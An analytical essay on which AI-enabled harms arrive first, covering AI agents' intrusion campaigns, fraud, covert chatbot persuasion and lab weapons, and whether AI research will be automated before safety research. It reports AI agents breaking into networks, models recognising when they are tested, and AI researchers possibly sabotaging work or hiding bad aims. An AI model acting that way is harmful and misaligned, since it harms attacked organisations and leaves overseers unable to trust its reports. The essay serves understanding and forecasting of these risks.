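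When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, most of their 17,600 recorded actions failed or led to nothing, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

Both cases fit the argument, but they are a poor guide to how common such intrusions are. Anthropic can only see misuse of its own models, and an AI-run campaign that fails against every target is much less likely to become public.

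### Failed attempts can give an intruder away

Each attempt may alert the defender, who can then block that method. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* notes that this discourages attackers from simply making more attempts. Some attacks rely on software flaws that defenders don't yet know about. These flaws are expensive to find, and using one carelessly may lead the software's makers to fix it.

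Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how well layers of defence hold up against a flood of attempts. If each of n layers fails with probability q, and attackers make N independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − qⁿ)ᴺ.

If a system has ten weak layers of defence that each fail 43% of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting through. If AI lets the attacker make 5,000 attempts, the chance rises to about 66%. Adding eight more layers of the same quality brings it back down to about one in 800. A modest amount of extra defence can therefore offset a thousandfold increase in attempts, but only if the layers fail independently, since five layers that open with the same stolen password count as one.

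The result changes if attackers learn from their failures and a layer stays open to an attacker who has broken it once. That attacker then gets through all ten weak layers after only about 13 failed attempts on average, so the defender has to catch the attacker along the way. In Lohn's example, each of 15 layers takes 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through is below 5%.

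But that protection depends heavily on how likely the defender is to notice each attempt. If that chance falls from 5% to 2.5%, about 70 of the 100,000 attackers get through.

Many defenders are inattentive. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender, writing in The Hacker News, argues that noisy AI attacks are easier to detect, but concedes that investigators often find clear signs of an intrusion that nobody acted on. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They argue that many such firms have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If an attack costs $5 to attempt and brings in $500 when it succeeds, to use Zugec's figures, it is profitable at any success rate above 1%, and a small firm becomes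 worth attacking.

### Why most criminals haven't switched

*Machine Speed is a lie*, by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry computer worm in 2017, reports that most criminals have not adopted generative AI. Ordinary software already automates much of their work, and they can buy the rest as a service from other criminals.

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. MalwareTech estimates that each attempt cost $2,500 to $12,500, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success. A large ransom would easily cover the failed attempts, but a criminal could hire several people for the same money. The test network also had no active defenders, so failed attempts couldn't alert anyone. Newer models probably succeed more often, so this comparison could change quickly.

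Extortion also tolerates less error than theft. A ransomware gang locks a company's data and sells the key, and Zugec points out that victims pay only if they trust that the key will work. Suppose a gang attacks 100 companies a year and 30 of them pay $100,000 each. If faulty software destroys the data in 5% of attacks, one or two of the paying victims won't get their data back. The gang keeps their money, but it loses $1 million if ten other victims hear about this and refuse to pay. Some newer groups cheat their victims anyway, since they don't expect to be around long enough to need a reputation.

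### Defenders can test on their own systems

Some defensive work tolerates unreliable AI as well as attack does. A company can have AI search its own software for flaws, and a false report does little harm if a quick test can rule it out. Google's Big Sleep agent found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, with other software and human reviewers checking its findings. Murphy and Stone report that Google fixed the flaw before the code reached the public, a head start attackers never get. Defenders can also test a fix on a copy of their system and reverse it if something breaks, which an intruder in someone else's network can't do.

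The properties of each task matter more than whether it is attack or defence. Searching for flaws in one's own code is easy to check, but watching a live network for intruders is not. Companies that write their own software and have staff to fix it should gain much more from AI than a small firm running an old program that nobody maintains.

Installing a fix takes longer than finding one, because a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. The Golden Gate Institute cites the July 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which caused widespread outages. Careful defenders test updates before installing them, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. Over the next few years, this delay may help attackers more than any difference between their AI and the defenders' AI.

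### Fraud

Fraud is the clearest case where attackers lose little when they fail, and a single success can bring in a lot of money. In early 2024, fraudsters used a faked video call to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses from internet crime at $20.9 billion in 2025. According to PPC Land, this is the first edition to count AI separately, and it links AI to 22,364 complaints and more than $893 million in losses. That is about 2% of the complaints but 4% of the losses, so the average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, almost twice the overall average. The US Treasury still cited the $893 million figure in its November 2026 warning about holiday scams (Stone, 2026, *Treasury Warns of Holiday Scams as AI Fraud Losses Top $893 Million*).

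The true amount is probably much higher, since victims can mention AI only if they noticed it, and they don't notice a good fake. Many victims also never report the crime. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a record $15.9 billion for reported scams, but cites estimates that the total is more than $500 billion a year.

Still, the FBI's yearly loss totals don't show an obvious jump when AI arrived. Losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, about 57% a year, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that period. From 2022 to 2025 they rose about 27% a year. Other things changed too, so this doesn't show that AI had no effect, but fraud was already growing fast without it.

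One reason may be that writing messages was never the slowest part of the work. If a gang spends four hours of every ten finding and contacting victims, and six handling the ones who reply and moving the money, an AI that did all the finding and contacting would raise the gang's output by at most two-thirds. An AI that can also talk to victims for weeks would matter much more, and the larger average loss in AI-related complaints may be an early sign of that. It could also mean that people who lose more describe the crime in more detail.

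### Persuasion

Political persuasion looks like an equally good fit, because the sender loses almost nothing when a voter ignores a message. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

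Outside such experiments, the effect almost disappears. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

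The single open conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point. The 1-point change could easily be chance, although a finer attitude scale did show a small effect.

The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The team then added economic news and suggested conversation topics for all users, but 40% of the group still never encountered the argument. A chatbot that forced the subject into every conversation would reach more people, but they would be more likely to notice and stop using it.

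Campaigns face the same obstacle. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds little sign that AI changed votes in the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more. Even if everyone who stayed had been persuaded as much as the people in the open conversations, the campaign would have gained about four to seven votes for every 10,000 people it texted. That could decide only an extremely close race.

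Tadepalli also notes that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, because many other things affect an election. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also doubts that success in experiments will easily turn into influence.

Propagandists get less feedback than fraudsters. A fraudster sees the money arrive, but a propagandist can't see how anyone voted, and so can't easily tell which of a million messages worked and send more like them. Each success also gains the propagandist only one vote.

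### Weapons that need a laboratory

Murphy and Stone point out that anyone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, whereas making a biological weapon requires a laboratory. An experiment there may take days or weeks to fail, and each failure uses up materials, risks injuring the experimenter and gives the authorities another chance to notice. If the tolerance hypothesis is right, AI will therefore make hacking easier much sooner than it makes physical weapons work easier. This prediction is not certain, because an attacker who wants mass casualties may accept many failures for one success.

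*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that call for similar skills. About 5% of those with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but that could be chance. An OpenAI study published in January 2024 tested written answers instead of laboratory work and found at most a small benefit from GPT-4.

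These results are consistent with the hypothesis but give it little support. So few people finished the tasks that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. The models it used are more than a year old and much weaker than today's. It also tested novices, so it can't show how much AI would help someone with laboratory training. And poor advice from AI could have produced the same result whether or not the work tolerates errors.

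The trial ran from June to August 2025 and Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September, so the two can be roughly compared. Models of about the same generation did most of the work of breaking into organisations but gave novices in a laboratory little measurable help. Some of that difference comes from the people, because the intruders were professionals who knew what to ask for.

### Which harms fit the predicted order

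| Harm | What a failed attempt costs the attacker | When the attacker knows it worked | Predicted | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Almost nothing | When the money arrives | Early | Early, and a small but costly share of reported losses |
| Breaking in to steal data | Little, unless the defender notices | Within minutes or hours | Early | Real campaigns since 2025, though most criminals don't use AI |
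| Locking data for ransom | The trust of future victims | When the victim pays | Later than theft | People still do most of the hands-on work |
| Political persuasion | Almost nothing | Perhaps never | Early | Strong in experiments, very weak in elections |
| Biological weapons | Time, materials and risk of arrest or injury | After weeks or longer | Late | No clear help to novices in trials |

Fraud and theft fit the hypothesis best. Ransomware and biological weapons are also consistent with it, but the evidence for those two is mostly that little has happened so far, and biological attacks were already extremely rare before AI.

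The espionage campaign is a less clear example of AI's dangers appearing first where attackers lose little by failing. Spies usually have more to lose from exposure than thieves do, so they should have been slower to rely on an AI that makes mistakes. But a state-sponsored group has less reason to fear prosecution. The known consequences were that Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, and the group may have been willing to accept that.

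Persuasion is the clearest exception. AI is highly skilled at it and failure has few consequences for the attacker, yet the harm has been small because propagandists were short of voters' attention, which better arguments don't provide. Intruders were instead short of skilled labour, which AI does provide.

Even the cases that fit the pattern don't show that tolerance for failure causes it. Murphy and Stone note that AI companies train their models heavily on code for commercial reasons, and that hacking is easy to practise in simulation. Hacking would therefore still have come before laboratory work if AI's skill alone determined the order.

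## Will AI research be automated before research on AI safety?

If AI takes over error-tolerant work first, companies may automate the research that makes AI more capable before the research that keeps it safe. Safety research tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to find out when they don't. The order matters because more capable AI could help build its own successors, and people might then have less time to learn whether they can trust those successors.

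### Why AI research tolerates failure

Jason Wei, who proposed verifier's law, argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a researcher's success depends on the best five works of their career. A researcher can have dozens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing one seminal work every few years. A defender in soccer, by contrast, can lose the match with a single mistake. Wei is writing about people, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that proposes experiments.

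Checking is also easy at small scale. Researchers can train two small models, one with a new idea and one without, and compare how well each predicts text it hasn't seen. The prediction error is called the *loss*, and *perplexity* expresses the same quantity on a different scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that this number is key to understanding how AI advances. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

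Suppose a small test costs $500, including the AI's work, and a real improvement saves $1 million in computing. The AI then pays for itself if more than one idea in 2,000 works.

Much past progress seems to have been of this kind. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result 12-fold, and better methods 3.7-fold. They cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trying different data and seeing how the model performs.

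### The final check is slow and expensive

An idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Patel and Han think better data may matter less at full scale, because a large model has room to learn from mediocre text too. They also think the main achievement of research on training methods was making huge runs possible. Large runs can become unstable or exceed the machines' memory, and a small test may not show either problem.

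*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. A company can't try a thousand ideas in runs of that length, so it has to filter them first. Suppose one idea in 100 would improve a full-size model, and a small test passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, the test passes 8 good ones and about 50 bad ones, so only 14% of the ideas that pass would improve the full-size model. A second, medium-sized test with the same error rates raises that share to 72%, if the two tests make unrelated errors.

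AI research therefore tolerates unreliable AI less well than mathematics with a proof checker does, and is more like laboratory science with an unusually quick first experiment. A bad idea that reaches the full-scale run wastes months and a lot of money, but the field recovers well from such mistakes because the company finds out that the idea failed.

### How good AI is at choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. Its eight research tasks include choosing training data and defending models against hostile prompts. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every attempt, did the programming. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least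 two per task, to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score of the 20 models, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it needed less than half the computing time that the best expert needed to reach the same result. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

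The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' results, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Forecasts depend heavily on which of the two trends is used. After two more years of doubling every three months, a model would need only about four minutes of computing to match what takes an expert 40 hours, which is hard to believe. Two more years of the slower trend would make the final results about three times better.

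The models also had a weakness that matters for unsupervised research. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result would hold, even though it had a reliable score to work with.

None of the 540 AI submissions that the team classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component new to the literature, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time and compute to invent one.

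These tasks are easier to check than much of the work at AI companies. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that a program can usually score in under ten minutes. On four of the tasks they also hid the score and the scoring method, so models had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts always had the score, so 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with people. An older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion, so progress without a score may be about as fast, but from a lower starting point.

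### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing and data, would suggest a slowdown.

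A faster fall doesn't show that AI caused it. gw points out that OpenAI is widely known to have struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model behind the jump as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did most of the research at an ordinary pace, and the gains appeared together when larger runs finally worked. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks any alternative has to improve on it.

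Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. The post calls this doubtful, though OpenAI admits that the sample of code was small.

Broader measures of capability don't settle the question either. The online writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents with the later change, but large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both changes if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI.

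Coding agents write most of the code at these companies, so they have surely helped. The published loss figures can't show how much.

### Why safety research may be harder to check

A developer can measure how well a model predicts text by testing it on similar text. Nobody can run an equivalent test of whether an AI will behave well in situations unlike any test, perhaps with more power than anyone has given it before. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

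*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes much of this work as "fuzzy", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. They worry that even if AI researchers don't sabotage the work, they could make errors that nobody detects, and that people could combine correct findings into an overconfident conclusion that a model is safe.

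Wei's description fits only part of safety research. Someone looking for a better way to train honest models can fail many times, since one method that works is enough. Someone certifying that a particular model is safe is like the soccer defender. Their mistakes are also harder to notice than a disappointing training run, because a flawed safety assessment may look fine until the model does something harmful.

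Alignment research is the part of safety research concerned with giving AI the right aims. Jan Leike, who works on it at Anthropic, wrote that most of it "is not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste (Leike, 2026). Anthropic therefore first gave its automated alignment researchers a problem about how weaker supervisors can oversee stronger AI, hoping that progress there would let them work on fuzzier questions.

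### Expensive to check, or impossible to check?

"Hard to check" covers several different problems, and some of them are much easier to solve than others.

| Why checking is hard | In AI research | In safety research | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| It costs a lot | Does a new design work in a full-size model? | Does a defence against hostile prompts survive full-scale training? | Money |
| The answer comes late | Will a new line of research pay off? | Was a forecast of how AI would misbehave correct? | Time |
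| Few people can judge | Is a long theoretical argument about training sound? | Is an explanation of a model's inner workings correct? | More experts, or AI that helps them |
| Nobody agrees on the standard | Does a chatbot have a good personality? | Is there enough evidence to supervise an AI less? | Agreement on what counts |
| The test itself is dangerous | Is it wise to let an AI redesign itself unsupervised? | Does a method control AI far more capable than people? | A safe substitute for the real test |

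Companies will probably automate work in the first row long before work in the last two, because in the first row they can make up for unreliable AI by spending more. AI research includes work in every row, but its most profitable questions are near the top, while some of the most important safety questions are near the bottom.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* focuses on the last row. Nobody can safely test whether a method controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by building one and watching what it does. According to the post, the crux is whether safety researchers can find feedback that is safe and fairly direct. If they can't, an AI could learn to produce work that looks good to human evaluators but isn't right.

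Success with today's models may not settle the question either. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that when models have taken on badly behaved personas so far, people could easily verify that something was wrong. That would be harder with a model that hid its bad aims.

### Why safety research might keep pace

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most developed reply in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He distinguishes three kinds of work, from easiest to hardest to evaluate: tasks with a number to improve, ordinary science, and conceptual research. He thinks much alignment research looks like ordinary science, in which people form a hypothesis, run an experiment and see whether others can repeat it. People have a good record of judging such work, even without a single score.

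To test whether a training method stops models from lying about failed tasks, a team can plant failures that only it knows about, train some models with the method and some without, and count the lies. An AI can propose a hundred variations of the method, and the team can rule out most of the bad ones by counting lies in the same way. This kind of safety research tolerates AI errors about as well as much of capabilities research does, and faster coding and cheaper experiments speed up both.

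Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating safety research when experiments or formal proofs can check the results. He expects a great deal of that work to help safely automate the remaining, more conceptual research. The plan depends on checkable research helping with questions that nobody can check directly, and critics doubt that it will. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith accepts that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate than safety research.

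*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* raises the possibility that alignment depends more on conceptual breakthroughs than capabilities research does. If so, an AI that recombines published ideas efficiently, as the models in TasteVal did, would help capabilities research more than alignment research.

### What the measurements show

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI speeds up the two kinds of research under the same conditions. The closest thing to a safety counterpart of TasteVal is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests how well AI judges research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, experienced safety researchers scored them, and models had to pick which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. With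 so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on which of a pair was better only 53% of the time. Discussing them and dropping low-confidence judgements raised agreement to 68%. The 77% figure comes from keeping only pairs with a wide gap in scores. Researchers' judgements of ordinary safety proposals may therefore not be a reliable standard for AI to match, though these proposals were written by one model and may also have been too similar to rank.

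This result doesn't show that AI is worse at safety research. TasteVal scores AI against the results of experiments, while Baig and colleagues measure its agreement with people's opinions beforehand. AI also seems weak at choosing what to work on in other kinds of research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Choosing problems may be the hard part of research in any field, and TasteVal doesn't test it.

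METR's finding that AI-designed evaluations were of no use to its staff does suggest a real difference, since evaluations are a standard part of safety work. Better evidence may be slow to arrive because, according to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, evaluations for hard-to-verify tasks are notoriously hard to create. Most people therefore probably judge AI's progress on those tasks from daily use.

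A fair comparison would use the same models, experts and computing budget on matched pairs of problems, one about making models more capable and the other about making them safer. Some pairs would have a visible score and others wouldn't. If AI did equally well on the scored capability and safety problems, the difficulty of automating safety research would come from checking the results rather than from the subject itself. TasteVal's task on hostile prompts suggests that suitable safety problems exist, but separate results for that task aren't public.

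### What to expect by the end of 2028

If checking is the limit on automation, AI will soon design most of the small experiments behind new models, and much of the safety research whose results can be scored, such as defences against hostile prompts. Decisions about how far to trust a new model will still wait for a few people, who will have far more AI-written evidence to read. Some of the errors in that evidence will be found only after a release.

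Carlsmith's view implies that safety experiments will speed up about as much as capabilities experiments. If so, other teams should be able to replicate the results of AI-run safety experiments about as often as those of human-run ones, and models should become as good as researchers at judging proposals. The rise in agreement after discussion is a small reason for hope, because it suggests that some disputes come from misreading or missing information, which AI could help fix.

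Both views assume that AI is about to greatly speed up research. If gw is right about OpenAI's loss, the recent fall should slow once the company has used up its backlog of delayed research and its spare computing power. If the fall continued at the same pace through several more generations of models, it would be much harder to explain without AI's help.

Companies could also change the order deliberately. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki under which each company would commit not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measures, until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Work that is easy to check would then have to wait for work that isn't. But nobody has a measure of understanding an AI that is as good as loss, so companies would be tempted to choose milestones that are easy to score.

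A limit on loss would also be incomplete. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't reflect what models learn through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart and the later model can do far more. A company could stay under a limit on loss alone while its models became much more capable.
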